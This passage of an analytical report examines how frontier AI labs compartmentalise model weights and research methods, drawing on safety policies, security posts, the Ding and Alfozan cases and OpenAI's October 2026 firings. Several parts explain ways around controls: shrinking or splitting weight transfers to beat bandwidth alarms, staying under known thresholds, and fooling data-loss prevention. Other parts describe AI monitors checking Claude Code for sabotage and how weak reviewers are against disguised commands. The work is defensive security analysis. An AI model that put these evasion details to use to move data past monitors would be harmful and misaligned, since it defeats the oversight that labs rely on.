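Anthropic replaced the whole policy in February 2026. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks every frontier lab should do. Anthropic doesn't promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations if other labs don't. It argues that if careful labs pause while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. In 2024, Aschenbrenner made much the same argument about security.

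Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, wrote in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that he expected some people to be upset by the move away from "hard commitments", and pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. GovAI, an AI governance research centre, concluded in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that honesty about constraints was better than maintaining commitments a company won't follow, but worried that other labs would use the change as an excuse. Zvi Mowshowitz was harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writing that Anthropic promises to make a good argument that its models are safe, and "They decide what is a good argument."

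Compartmentalization now appears among Anthropic's recommendations, with a different purpose from the one it had in 2023. Anthropic recommends it to limit an AI model's opportunities for sabotage. For labs whose models can automate AI research, it also recommends "strong internal compartmentalization, controls and/or monitoring" to keep everyone, "up to and including the company's CEO", from getting around the rules on how they may use the models.

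Few companies have proposed in writing to restrain their own chief executive. But the proposal divides power over the models, not knowledge of how to build them. A lab could stop its executives from using an unrestricted model to plan a cyberattack and still let every researcher read every training recipe. The "and/or" also means that a lab could rely on monitoring alone and build no compartments.

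A clause on which Anthropic employees can read the company's Risk Reports offers better evidence of real divisions. Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months, assessing the dangers of its models and its protections against them. It used to promise all "regular-clearance" staff the full text. Since July 2026 it has promised the full text to at least 200 employees, and a version with minimal redactions to the rest. Anthropic explained that some information was sensitive enough to merit "greater internal compartmentalization, especially in light of the company's ongoing growth".

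Two hundred people would be 8% of Anthropic's workforce as of February 2026, but that number is a minimum and the real group may be much larger. Still, the clause is a binding rule that keeps named documents from part of the staff, and Anthropic changed it in the direction one would expect from Amodei's remarks about company size. The phrase "regular-clearance" also implies that some employees have a higher clearance, which fits the October 2024 plan. The clause doesn't specify whether the hidden passages are about training methods, security weaknesses or something else.

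Like OpenAI in its 2023 redaction clause, Anthropic revealed its internal divisions while explaining who could read its safety reports. The two subjects overlap because a full account of a model's risks has to include some of how the lab built it. Anthropic also relies on employees who have read the full report to object if the public version hides something important, so removing people from the list of readers leaves fewer who could notice.

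### Anthropic's security roadmap

Anthropic now publishes the plans for its own security in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which it updates every few months. The policy describes these plans as public goals that Anthropic will grade itself on, "not hard commitments". In the version of 19 October 2026, Anthropic (2026) set two security goals that affect employees.

By 1 January 2027, Anthropic wants to be moving toward "eyes on everything", which means keeping central records of all critical AI development and using AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders, whether human or AI. Such a system could detect a researcher suddenly opening forty documents from another team, but it would not necessarily stop the researcher from reading them. The records might also become a target for spies, since they would contain a complete account of how Anthropic develops its models.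 Access to them would need to be more restricted than access to most of the projects they describe.

Anthropic aims to achieve "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements by 1 July 2027. These would harden its systems against attempts to compromise its weights and training. That deadline may be late by Anthropic's own forecast, because the company thinks AI could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027.

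The roadmap also shows that Anthropic changed its mind about isolated networks, a central part of the SL5 draft. In May 2026 Anthropic (2026) was "skeptical" that they would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes of its main workflows under extreme security, chiefly to measure how much productivity would fall. It didn't publish the result, although the argument over compartments lacks measurements of this kind. It also planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had given physical security less attention.

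Anthropic shares the unredacted roadmap with all full-time employees. It evidently considers its security plans less sensitive than parts of its Risk Reports, or thinks it can't carry out the plans unless everyone knows them.

### Google DeepMind and the RAND levels

Google DeepMind's framework is built around Critical Capability Levels, the points at which a model could do severe harm without precautions. The first version had its own security scale, from 0 to 4. One of the middle levels would have changed the company's tools so that no single person outside the core research team could access a model's raw weights, with exceptions for business need. The restriction would have separated the core team from the rest of Google, but it covered only the weights, and at a company of Google's size the core team could be hundreds of people.

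In February 2025, DeepMind replaced the scale with RAND's. DeepMind recommended roughly SL2 for most of the dangerous abilities on its list, SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could fully automate it. The September 2025 version kept these levels and added harmful manipulation to the list.

Using RAND's scale makes DeepMind easier to compare with other labs, but the comparison is limited because DeepMind adopted the general aim of each level, which is to stop certain attackers, but not RAND's list of measures. It could aim for SL3 and let 60 people copy the weights, three times RAND's limit, if it believed its other defences would stop the same attackers.

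The levels are also recommendations to the whole field. DeepMind wrote in 2025 that whether it adopts the framework's measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones, and Anthropic rewrote its policy on similar grounds a year later. Because the security sections are about the theft of weights, they contain no promise about which researchers may learn a training method. The reported publication delays are therefore still the best evidence that DeepMind guards its methods, though they are evidence only that it guards them from outsiders.

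### Who checks

At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders reviews the evidence on each model and recommends safeguards. The chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board can reverse the decision. The 2023 framework provided for outside audits of the model ratings "and corresponding mitigations", which in principle included any new compartments, but the advisory group would decide how often. Since 2025 OpenAI has required regular third-party audits of its security controls and promised to summarise the findings publicly.

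The standards it names for these audits, such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001, are common throughout the software industry. An auditor typically checks whether the company follows its own rules, for instance that managers review access every quarter. A company whose rules let all researchers read all research code can therefore still pass. The *Frontier Governance Framework* adds a yearly assessment that OpenAI carries out itself. If OpenAI finds that it hasn't followed the framework, it must draw up a plan to fix the problem, but this requirement covers only its duties under the European code.

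DeepMind's second version assigned the review of its plans to internal bodies, including its own safety council and a compliance council at Google.

Anthropic's arrangements are the most elaborate. In 2023 it made one employee responsible for the policy and required a quarterly report to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group with no financial stake in the company. The report had to list any deficiencies, so the board should have learned if the work on dividing the code fell behind. A year later Anthropic published four cases in which it had not fully followed its policy. All four concerned model testing, and in one of them a round of tests finished three days late. Disclosing such a short delay suggests that the company takes its rules fairly seriously. But the deadline for compartments had not arrived, so their absence from the list doesn't show whether that work was on schedule.

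Under the 2026 policy, staff can report violations anonymously. Anthropic must have outside experts review a Risk Report only if the Trust asks, or if the report is heavily redacted and covers a model that can automate AI research. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they see nearly everything the public version leaves out. They could therefore judge whether Anthropic's account of its internal access rules is detailed and plausible, but they cannot publish confidential details.

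About once a year, an outside firm also checks whether Anthropic has followed the policy's main procedures. Anthropic limits this check to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so the firm can confirm that 200 employees received the full Risk Report but does not have to check whether other employees could open it.

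## What the labs say they have built

OpenAI and Anthropic have also described security systems that they say are already in use. These descriptions are much more specific than the safety frameworks. A framework might commit a company to limiting access by job function, whereas a technical post can explain what happens when an engineer asks to open a particular file. But the companies choose what to describe, and they have disclosed far more about protecting weights than about protecting research methods.

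### An access request at OpenAI

OpenAI's June 2024 post about its research supercomputers announced the deny-by-default rule and explained how employees get access to sensitive resources. OpenAI wrote that the supercomputers must protect model weights, algorithmic secrets and other sensitive assets, and that protecting unreleased weights matters most.

An OpenAI engineer who needs to copy the weights of an unreleased model to another server first signs in through Entra ID, Microsoft's account management system, which can require further proof of identity if a login looks risky. Signing in doesn't give access to the weights, so the engineer then searches for the storage account in AccessManager, a service OpenAI built to handle permissions.

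AccessManager uses an AI model, GPT-4 at the time of the post, to suggest a role that would open the storage account. A role is a bundle of permissions, and OpenAI wants people to choose narrow ones because an engineer who needs one storage account might otherwise request a role that opens hundreds. The model can suggest the wrong role, so the engineer checks the suggestion, and so do the approvers if the role requires more than one person's consent.

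AccessManager then sends the request to the approvers OpenAI has chosen for that resource. Some resources have lenient rules, but storage that contains weights requires "multi-party approval". The post doesn't specify how many people must approve or whether any of them must work outside the engineer's team.

If the approvers agree, an engineer at OpenAI gets access to the storage for a set period, and that access expires unless someone renews it. The engineer reaches the storage through a private connection, and the network blocks transfers to any internet address that isn't on OpenAI's approved list.

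The post is vaguest about what records this process leaves. OpenAI lists "auditability", the ability to check afterwards who had access to what, as an aim, but it doesn't describe any logs. It also has systems for detecting theft but deliberately withholds the details. The 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* adds a little, describing detailed logs for unreleased weights and limits on how quickly staff can use the internal tools that reach a model's parameters.

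Expiring permissions can greatly reduce the number of accounts that can open a model's weights. Suppose ten different engineers each month need the weights for one week. If they keep their permissions, 120 accounts can open the weights after a year. If the permissions expire after a week, only two or three accounts can open them at any given time, so a hacker who takes over an engineer's account probably can't use it to open the weights. Expiry protects methods less, because people remember them after their access ends.

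### Whether the system covers research methods

Readers can't tell from the post whether OpenAI used AccessManager to enforce its tents, because the only example it gives of a research resource that needs several approvals is storage containing weights. OpenAI could enforce a tent by putting the project's code under a separate rule, with the project's leaders as the only approvers. The tent would then be the list of people with the right role.

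Two security measures in OpenAI's post do not show that it restricted knowledge of its training methods within the company. OpenAI says it limits access to "secrets" by role, but it uses the word to mean passwords and digital keys. It also requires more than one person to approve changes to the code that runs its infrastructure, which makes the code harder to sabotage but may not stop people from reading it.

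OpenAI also says that exceptions for research are vital in some cases, with other safeguards to compensate. It doesn't say how common they are. The compartments would stay mostly intact if only three research managers who combine other teams' work had exceptions, but not if every senior researcher did.

An outside consultancy and an internal team have both attacked the research environment to test it, according to the post, but OpenAI published no results. OpenAI also doesn't say whether either team tested the compartments, which would mean starting with an ordinary researcher's account and counting how many other projects the team could open.

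OpenAI published the post in the same month as Aschenbrenner's essay on the labs' poor security and used the post to advertise security jobs, so it had reasons to make its systems look good. But it named nine contributors, and hundreds of employees must have used AccessManager and could have contradicted an invented account. The post is therefore good evidence that OpenAI had real controls on access to weights by mid-2024. It doesn't address Aschenbrenner's complaint that too many people knew the methods.

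### Two-party control at Anthropic

Anthropic has described "two-party control" repeatedly since 2023. Its July 2023 post, *Frontier Model Security*, recommended the control to all frontier labs and compared it to a vault that opens only with two people's keys. Under this design, nobody has permanent access to the most important systems. An employee asks a coworker for temporary access and gives a business reason.

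Anthropic wanted labs to apply the rule to every system they use to develop, train, host or deploy frontier models, including the systems that contain their training methods. It wrote that it "is implementing" the rule, which leaves unclear how much of the work was done. The British government also asked how Anthropic secures its weights. The company's response, *Security controls including securing model weights*, gives no details of its own and refers readers to a blog post.

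According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), an employee who needs access to model weights must log in with a physical security key, write a justification and get a second person's authorization at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. The report is about weights. Anthropic writes that a broader security programme protects its other intellectual property, but the report doesn't describe that part of the programme.

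By February 2026, the rule applied to weights "and other sensitive resources", according to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). Those resources might include training code, but they could also be customer data or digital keys. Anthropic removed part of the description for public safety reasons, and the missing text may specify which resources the rule covers.

Under two-party control, a thief must find an accomplice or deceive a colleague. Deceiving a colleague may be fairly easy if the colleague approves requests all day and nearly all of them are legitimate. Anthropic employees do a similar kind of review when they approve commands written by the company's coding assistant, Claude Code. The *Risk Report* describes this review as weak even against simple attempts to make a command look relevant, probably because reviewers almost never see a malicious one and stop being careful. People may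 pay more attention when a coworker asks for the company's most valuable files, but the same problem could arise.

Anthropic does not promise that the control will stop the employees it applies to. Its ASL-3 security standard excludes "sophisticated" insiders, whom the 2025 report defines as those who have lasting access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. The definition does not depend on skill, so the standard does not cover an engineer with server access who copies the weights out of spite, even with little planning. This supports Greenblatt's reading of Anthropic's policy change that month. In the *Risk Report*, Anthropic acknowledges that defending against such insiders would take more investment in security than it had made.

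Anthropic also took a long time to get close to its 2023 design, in which nobody has permanent access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide effort, begun in April 2026, that reduced the number of "human and automated accounts with standing access" to systems that contain weights or customer data. Some accounts therefore still had permanent access almost three years after Anthropic had recommended against it. Many of them may have belonged to programs that need the weights to answer customers, and an account on a system that contains weights can't necessarily copy the weights. But the 2023 post alone would have given readers too favourable an impression of Anthropic's access controls.

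### Why bandwidth limits don't protect a page of notes

Deny-by-default egress restricts where data can go. Anthropic's 2025 report describes a second network control, a limit on how much data can leave a secure environment in a given time. If someone tries to send out more than usual, the security team can notice and block the transfer.

Like the slow server that RAND suggested, the limit depends on the weights being large. Anthropic's *Risk Report* describes them as "multi-terabyte". Suppose a lab has a two-terabyte model (two trillion bytes) and allows one megabyte (one million bytes) to leave every second. The one-megabyte limit and the other file sizes below do not come from Anthropic.

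| What the thief sends | Size | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | 2 terabytes | 23 days |
| The code for a training run | 50 megabytes | 50 seconds |
| A page of notes on a training method | 3 kilobytes | 0.003 seconds |

The security team has more than three weeks to notice the theft of the weights, but no realistic chance of noticing the theft of the notes from the amount of traffic. Lowering the limit doesn't help, because making the page of notes take a whole day would mean letting out only one byte, roughly one letter, every 29 seconds, which is too slow for anyone to work on the network.

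A thief can also steal the weights faster. Storing each number less precisely might shrink the file to a quarter of its size, which cuts the 23 days to about six and usually does only modest damage to the model. If the limit applies to each machine separately, a thief who controls 20 machines can send out the full-size file in little more than a day. The lab therefore needs to limit total traffic, and someone has to respond to the alarm before the transfer finishes.

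When Anthropic was activating its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, it called its limits on data leaving its systems preliminary. It expected them to become low enough "over time" to make undetected theft very difficult, so they evidently weren't that low yet. Setting the limits had already been useful in another way, because Anthropic had to find out what data was leaving and why.

A deny-by-default rule protects methods better than a size limit does, because it blocks data by destination. It would stop a hacker inside OpenAI's research network from sending even a one-page description of a method to an unapproved server. The hacker may still be able to send it through an approved service, so OpenAI tries to keep the list of approved services short by routing traffic through private connections where it can.

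Anthropic also reports that its 2026 effort set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default, about two years after OpenAI described the same rule for its research environment. Anthropic may have had narrower restrictions before then, but it evidently didn't have every basic control in 2023, when Amodei claimed its security was far better than that of most companies its size.

### New barriers in 2026

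Both labs tightened their research environments in 2026, mainly because they were worried about what their own models could do. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) attributes its changes to a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and to preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach OpenAI's "Critical" level for hacking ability.

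OpenAI now requires stronger isolation for programs that run model-written code. It has also separated its networks so that breaking into one program should not, by itself, let an intruder reach the internet or other internal networks. It removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced "standing privileges", or permanent permissions. In 2024 it said that permissions for sensitive resources expire, so the permanent ones may have been for systems it considered less sensitive.

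These changes delayed OpenAI's work and used more computing power. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. When it published the statement, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and a significant number of Astra jobs couldn't resume until OpenAI had moved them to more secure environments. Closer monitoring of the models' behaviour used extra computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models used.

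The delay to its next model makes OpenAI's statement more believable, because a company that only wanted to look secure would probably have chosen something less disruptive. But the delay doesn't show that OpenAI did everything it had promised. In 2025 it promised to halt work on a Critical model until it knew what security would be enough, yet some Astra training continued in environments that met the new requirements. OpenAI could argue that this kept the promise, since it had determined only that Astra might be Critical and had defined stricter security for it.

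Anthropic reported a similar disruption after its security team decided in early April that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Its Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-funded attackers, and its staff were using so many AI agents that ordinary access controls no longer worked well. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new product features. Some researchers also temporarily left model training to work on security and safeguards. Teams had to meet strict criteria before returning, and most had done so by early summer.

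The new barriers mostly restrict programs, AI agents and hackers. A researcher who could read another team's training recipe in March could presumably still read it in September, unless the lab had removed permanent access to the system that held it. Moving researchers between teams might weaken compartments a little, because people take what they know with them.

Isolation could still help keep projects apart, because an employee can't use an AI agent to collect another team's methods if the agent can open only the files of the project it is working on. Neither lab says that it isolates research projects from each other, though. They may separate risky programs from safe ones and leave all the research together.

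Monitoring could also detect an agent that collects material from many projects, but Anthropic's *Risk Report* shows that people can check little of this activity themselves. In February 2026, an AI supervisor reviewed at least 10% of the code edits and commands that Claude Code produced for more than 90% of employees. It flagged about 10,000 cases a week. Other AI models filtered and summarised these, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. The supervisor was looking for sabotage and other misbehaviour by Claude, so it might not flag an employee's request to summarise another team's results.

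Anthropic's 2025 report suggested that weights "and other key assets" might eventually need isolated networks, which the company prototyped in 2026. It planned a very small mock-up with a few tightly limited remote connections. *Previous goals*, Anthropic's archive of old security targets, records that the company postponed the first phase from 15 May to 30 September to concentrate on broader improvements. By October, Anthropic had listed the controls that an isolated network would need and begun to install them in its working systems. Such a network, like OpenAI's offline computers, would keep remote hackers away from methods but would not stop colleagues from seeing them.

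### Google DeepMind

There is less public evidence about Google DeepMind's internal controls, and they can't be similarly reconstructed from its safety framework. The 2024 plan to limit access to raw weights doesn't show that Google built the control, and the 2025 versions of the framework only recommend RAND's security levels.

Tracing an access request through Google's systems would require knowing how a researcher makes the request, who approves it and when the permission ends. For code and research data, it also matters whether a researcher on one Gemini team can open another team's experiments.

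Customers can use Claude through Google's cloud, and Anthropic requires outside partners that run its models to have security equivalent to its own. The requirements include role-based access, code review by more than one person, audit logs and protections against insiders. They give some indirect information about the Google systems that run Claude, but not about the rules DeepMind's researchers work under.

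### Which controls protect methods

| Control | Protects weights | Protects algorithmic secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Approval by a second person | Yes | Only if the lab applies it to code and documents |
| Permissions that expire | Yes | Partly, since people remember what they read |
| Blocking outgoing connections by default | Yes | Against many hackers, but not against memory |
| Bandwidth limits | Yes | Hardly at all |
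| Limits on where staff can store weights | Yes | No |
| Approved devices and software only | Yes | Mostly against hackers |
| Isolation of AI-written programs | Yes | Against hijacked programs and AI agents, if methods are outside their reach |

The first two controls are the most useful for compartmentalization because they can separate one colleague from another. A lab that already has a system for approving access to weights could extend it to research code, but this would take more staff time. A few dozen engineers might need to copy weights in a given month, while hundreds of researchers open code and experimental results every day. If each of 300 researchers needed two approvals a week and each approval took five minutes, the approvers would spend 50 hours a week on them, which is more than a full-time job. Researchers would also lose time waiting.

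A lab could reduce the burden by approving people once for a whole project, as OpenAI reportedly does with its tents. This protects less, because an approved researcher can then open everything in the project.

### What the labs leave out

The published descriptions omit most of the numbers an outsider would need to judge the compartments. OpenAI doesn't say how many employees can open the weights, how many approvers a request needs or how long a permission lasts. Anthropic reported that security staff made up 5.2% of its employees in May 2025, but it doesn't say how many employees can request access to the weights. It also reported adding more than 100 controls for ASL-3 but described only some of them.

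Anthropic says it removes details from its roadmap partly to protect intellectual property and partly to avoid telling attackers too much about its current defences. The second is a good reason to keep some numbers secret. If a lab's alarm goes off when 50 gigabytes leave the network in a day, a thief who knows this can send out 40 gigabytes a day and copy a two-terabyte model in 50 days without setting it off.

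The argument for secrecy is weaker for the number of cleared staff. A spy who learns that 80 people can copy the weights still doesn't know who they are, and could probably make a decent guess from LinkedIn job titles without knowing the number. A lab could publish a rough range, such as "fewer than 100", which would let outsiders compare it with RAND's limits without helping a thief much. A small number would also be good publicity, so a lab's silence might mean that its number is large, but it might equally mean that its lawyers don't want to publish a number they would have to keep up to date.

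Some of what the labs withhold from the public is widely available inside them. In one 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it had removed text that was commercially sensitive or might help people misuse its models. It made the removed text available to an internal team that tests the report's arguments and to "technical employees of Anthropic more broadly", who are probably a large share of the company. The removed text may not have included any training methods, however, and Anthropic could restrict its most valuable methods to much smaller groups without mentioning them in a risk report.

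## Court records and dismissals

Labs have less control over what they disclose in court than over what they publish in a blog post. Under US federal law, information counts as a trade secret only if it is valuable because others don't know it and its owner took "reasonable measures" to keep it secret. A company that sues over stolen methods therefore has to explain how it protected them, and its employees may have to defend that explanation under oath.

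Trade secret law requires only that precautions be reasonable for the company and the information. They don't have to be good enough to stop an intelligence service. Confidentiality agreements, passwords and some limits on access are often enough. A successful case can therefore confirm that a lab had limits without showing that they were strict. The law also gives labs a reason to keep access lists, because a lab that lets every employee read a training recipe will find it harder to sue an employee who takes it.

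### Google's access rules in the Ding case

The most detailed record concerns Linwei Ding, a software engineer whom Google hired in 2019. A grand jury indicted Ding in March 2024 on four counts of stealing trade secrets. By February 2025 he faced seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage, according to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National in Relation to Alleged Plan*. A federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on all fourteen counts in January 2026.

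The Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) describes Google's security at length. Google had guards and cameras at its buildings, and some floors opened only to certain employees' badges. It logged file transfers, checked every device that joined its network and automatically limited what staff could access while travelling in China, North Korea or Iran. All employees signed a promise to keep the company's secrets.

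Most of the measures in the indictment are perimeter security. Only one sentence covers compartmentalization. In it, prosecutors wrote that Google restricted the secrets in the case to "a subset of employees whose job duties related to the subject matter". This description of access by job role is the clearest public evidence that Google divides technical information among its own staff. Prosecutors gave no number, and at a company of Google's size the subset could be 50 people or 20,000.

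The verdict adds some support, because jurors could not properly have convicted Ding of stealing trade secrets without accepting that Google's measures were reasonable. They did not have to decide whether the subset was small, or whether everyone in it needed everything they could open.

### What one job role opened

Ding's own access suggests that the role was broad. He worked on the software that runs Google's supercomputing data centres, including software to make GPUs work efficiently. GPUs are the chips used for most AI training. Google buys them from another company and also designs its own AI chips, called TPUs.

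Prosecutors sorted the stolen secrets into seven categories. Two concern Google's GPU machines and the software that coordinates them, which was close to Ding's job. Another two concern a custom network card that Google used with its GPUs, so he may well have needed some of that information too. The remaining three concern TPUs, including the instruction sets and internal specifications of the chip's main components.

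It is less obvious why an engineer working on GPU software needed the internal specifications of a different chip, though the data centres used both kinds, which may have been a good reason. But the indictment describes Ding's authorization as covering confidential information about the data centres' hardware, their software platform and the AI models they supported. Google seems to have approved Ding for a whole field of work, whereas a strict need-to-know rule would have required a reason for each part.

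If Google had split this field into separate compartments for TPUs, GPUs and networking, and had cleared Ding only for GPUs and networking, he could not have opened the material in three of the seven categories, but he could still have taken the material in the other four.

The case is weaker evidence about how Google protects algorithmic secrets. The stolen material would help a company build a computing system for training large models, but none of the seven categories covers Gemini's design or how it is trained. Google DeepMind's researchers may work under stricter or looser rules than the data-centre engineers did.

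### A thousand files in a year

Ding uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023. He copied the contents of Google's files into Apple Notes on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those. Prosecutors wrote that this helped him avoid immediate detection.

Google had a data loss prevention system, which watches for sensitive material leaving a network. TechTarget's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* says the system "somehow missed" the use of Apple Notes, possibly because such systems often recognise a sensitive file by its label, name or exact contents, and a new PDF made from pasted text would match none of these. The upload may also have escaped notice because it went to Google Cloud, which Google can hardly block its own staff from reaching. A rule that approves a service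 by its address also lets through an employee's personal account on that service. A lab that blocks outbound traffic by default has the same problem with any outside service it approves, unless it also checks whose account receives the data.

Google eventually noticed an upload that Ding made from China on 2 December 2023, when he sent more files to a second personal account. Six days later he told a Google investigator that he wanted a record of his work and had no plans to leave. He then signed a statement that he had deleted all his copies, but did not mention the 1,000 earlier files.

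On 29 December, three days after Ding resigned, Google learned that he had presented himself as the chief executive of a Chinese start-up at an investor conference in Beijing. Google then suspended his network access, searched his activity history and found the earlier uploads. The search came 19 months after the first upload and three weeks after he had admitted to a smaller offence. FBI agents searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before his one-way flight to Beijing.

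A colleague had also scanned Ding's badge at the office on three days in December when he was in China. Google had an alert, called the "Impossible Location Signal", that compared where an employee's badge opened a door with where the employee's account connected to the network. If Ding was logged in from China on those days, the scans should have set off the alert instead of hiding his absence. The indictment doesn't record whether they did. Google discovered the scans when it reviewed camera footage on or about 29 December.

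Readers can give these details more weight than the opening description of Google's security, because they are embarrassing for Google. They also show that Google had authorized Ding to read about the data centres, so he did not break into a compartment, and the access rule worked as designed. The failures were in monitoring what he copied and reading the logs.

### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

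*Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (Kanchwala, 2026) summarises the complaint against Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer who joined OpenAI in July 2025. According to the complaint, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder on 30 September 2026 in an executive conference room that Alfozan was not supposed to enter. The recorder was hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. OpenAI concluded that someone had installed it about two days earlier. Agents arrested Alfozan on 9 October, and OpenAI fired him. He has pleaded not guilty.

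Prosecutors charged Alfozan with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations, a crime that carries up to five years in prison. They did not charge him with stealing trade secrets, so they don't have to prove that OpenAI took reasonable measures to protect its research. The case has therefore produced less information about OpenAI's controls than the Ding case did about Google's.

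Alfozan had no authorization to use the room, but security cameras filmed him entering it, according to Ortutay and Marcelo (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly*. The lack of authorization therefore did not physically keep him out. He might have followed someone through a locked door, or the door might have been open to anyone in the building. If it was open, OpenAI's fingerprint scanners, which the press had reported a year earlier, did not cover one of the company's most sensitive rooms.

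An executive meeting room is also a weak point in any system of tents, because leaders who oversee several closed projects may discuss them there. Prosecutors wrote that people used this room to discuss proprietary research as well as commercial and strategic plans. A recorder there could collect material from many tents even if its owner was cleared for none of them.

Prosecutors say they found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's personal computer, including dozens of recordings made at OpenAI throughout September, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). If the recorder behind the television was installed around the 28th, it can't have made most of the September recordings. Some may come from a second recorder, which OpenAI allegedly found in Alfozan's bag. He may also have been entitled to attend some of the recorded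 conversations, and those recordings would show that he kept what he heard, but not that he got past an internal barrier.

Prosecutors wrote that many of the recordings include discussions of "what may be trade secrets". Alfozan's lawyers replied that the government had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or working as an unregistered agent of Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors answered that their investigation wasn't finished. They also say that a member of the Saudi royal family repeatedly tried to recruit Alfozan for a new AI venture. By mid-October, they had not said what Alfozan intended to do with the recordings.

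Prosecutors further allege that Alfozan uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones, according to *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (Moon, 2026). A network rule might have stopped the uploads if he made them from a company machine, but not the photographs, because photographing a screen with a phone doesn't use the company's network. The only complete protection against photographs is to keep the file off the employee's screen, which is the purpose of compartments.

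A magistrate judge allowed Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond in late November. Prosecutors asked a federal judge to reverse the decision, and KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reported that the court would hear the request on 3 December. Jury selection is due to begin on 20 January 2027. Witnesses at a trial could explain who was allowed into the room and how OpenAI enforced the rule.

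### Asking an AI tool where the executives will be

The allegation most relevant to compartmentalization is that Alfozan used an AI tool meant for OpenAI's staff to find internal documents about executives visiting Saudi Arabia and to learn which officials were most likely to meet Saudi ministers, according to a court filing described by AsiaOne. Kanchwala reports that before 28 September Alfozan also asked a productivity tool about buildings, meeting rooms, calendars and "leadership and exec" locations.

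A company can build such a tool in two ways. It can give the tool its own account with permission to read almost everything, but then the tool may show employees material they aren't cleared for. Or it can make the tool use each employee's permissions, so that it searches only what that person could already read.

The second design is much safer, but it still weakens compartments. Suppose a tent's membership is secret. A calendar shows that five people meet every Tuesday, a seating plan puts them in the same locked room, and an expense report shows that they all visited the same chip supplier. Any employee may open these documents, but hardly anyone would think to read all three. An AI tool can read them in seconds and name the five people, who become obvious targets for a recruiter or a spy. At RAND's highest level for algorithmic secrets, even colleagues don't know who works in a compartment,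 and such a tool would make that secrecy very hard to achieve.

Alfozan's alleged searches would have been possible under either design. Many companies also leave travel plans and room locations open to all staff, so the filing is not evidence that the tool revealed anything from a tent. It does show that an employee with no role in executive travel could ask the tool about it and, if the allegation is right, get useful answers. Permissions that seemed harmless when finding a document took an afternoon may need to be much narrower once an AI can find and combine everything they cover. This also applies to permissions for code in a monorepo.

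These tools also help investigators. An engineer who asks which executives will meet Saudi ministers has put the purpose in writing, whereas the log entries from browsing forty folders could each have an innocent explanation. OpenAI could screen such questions as employees ask them, much as Anthropic uses an AI supervisor to review its coding assistant's work. In this case, though, the alleged plan was discovered through the recorder itself, after the questions about rooms and calendars.

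### Three dismissals in October 2026

Companies can also enforce secrecy without going to court. OpenAI fired three safety researchers at the start of October 2026. *OpenAI Fires Safety Researchers as Confidentiality and AI Oversight Collide* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes the reason as alleged mishandling of confidential information. Washenko had reported that the information allegedly went to an external AI safety group.

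A dismissal is much weaker evidence than a conviction. OpenAI did not need to show a judge what the three employees had shared, how it had classified the material or whether they knew the rule. Outsiders still can't reconcile the two accounts of Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024, even though that dispute concerned only one person and one document.

The significance of the dismissals depends on what the researchers allegedly shared. If it was a training recipe, OpenAI was protecting an algorithmic secret, and outsiders would want to know why safety staff had it. But the outside group may have needed the material to check OpenAI's claims if it was a test result showing that a model behaved badly, in which case the company was protecting more its reputation than a technical secret. Abdullahi connects the dismissals to this second concern, writing that they raised questions about oversight and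 independent testing.

The law gives staff in this position limited protection, because the whistleblower clause in California's SB 53 covers certain reports to government authorities but not disclosures to a private safety group. A researcher who thinks outside experts should see a worrying result may therefore have to choose between telling an official who might not understand it and breaking company rules to tell an expert.

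The dismissals could still affect compartments inside the company. Safety researchers often need to know how a model was trained to judge its risks, so they can be among the people with the widest access. If OpenAI's managers concluded that this access was the problem, they might reduce it, as Anthropic did with its full risk reports.

### Tracing a leak back to its source

OpenAI has also reportedly used a custom version of ChatGPT to trace leaks. This claim comes from press reports, not a court record, so it deserves less confidence than the filings. It is technically plausible because a model with access to internal documents and messages could compare them with a published article, find the closest matches and list the people who could have read them.

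Such a list is more useful when the compartments are small. If 3,000 employees could have read a fact that appears in an article, the company has 3,000 suspects, compared with 40 if the fact was known only inside a tent of 40 people. If the article also contains a fact from a second tent of 60, and only five people belong to both tents, the company can start with those five. However, two people might have leaked one fact each, or a member of one tent might have overheard the other tent's fact.

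Compartments deter leaks even when they don't physically prevent them, because members of a small group know that few people would be suspected. But comparing texts to find a leak's source requires a published text, so it doesn't help against an engineer who quietly takes knowledge to a rival.

The tool would also create a new risk because it has to be able to read every tent to search for matches, which few if any employees can do. Anyone who took over its account could bypass all the compartments at once. The tool can show only who had access to the information. Investigators still have to find out who passed it on, and they could easily blame the wrong one of the five.

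### The thefts that never reach a court

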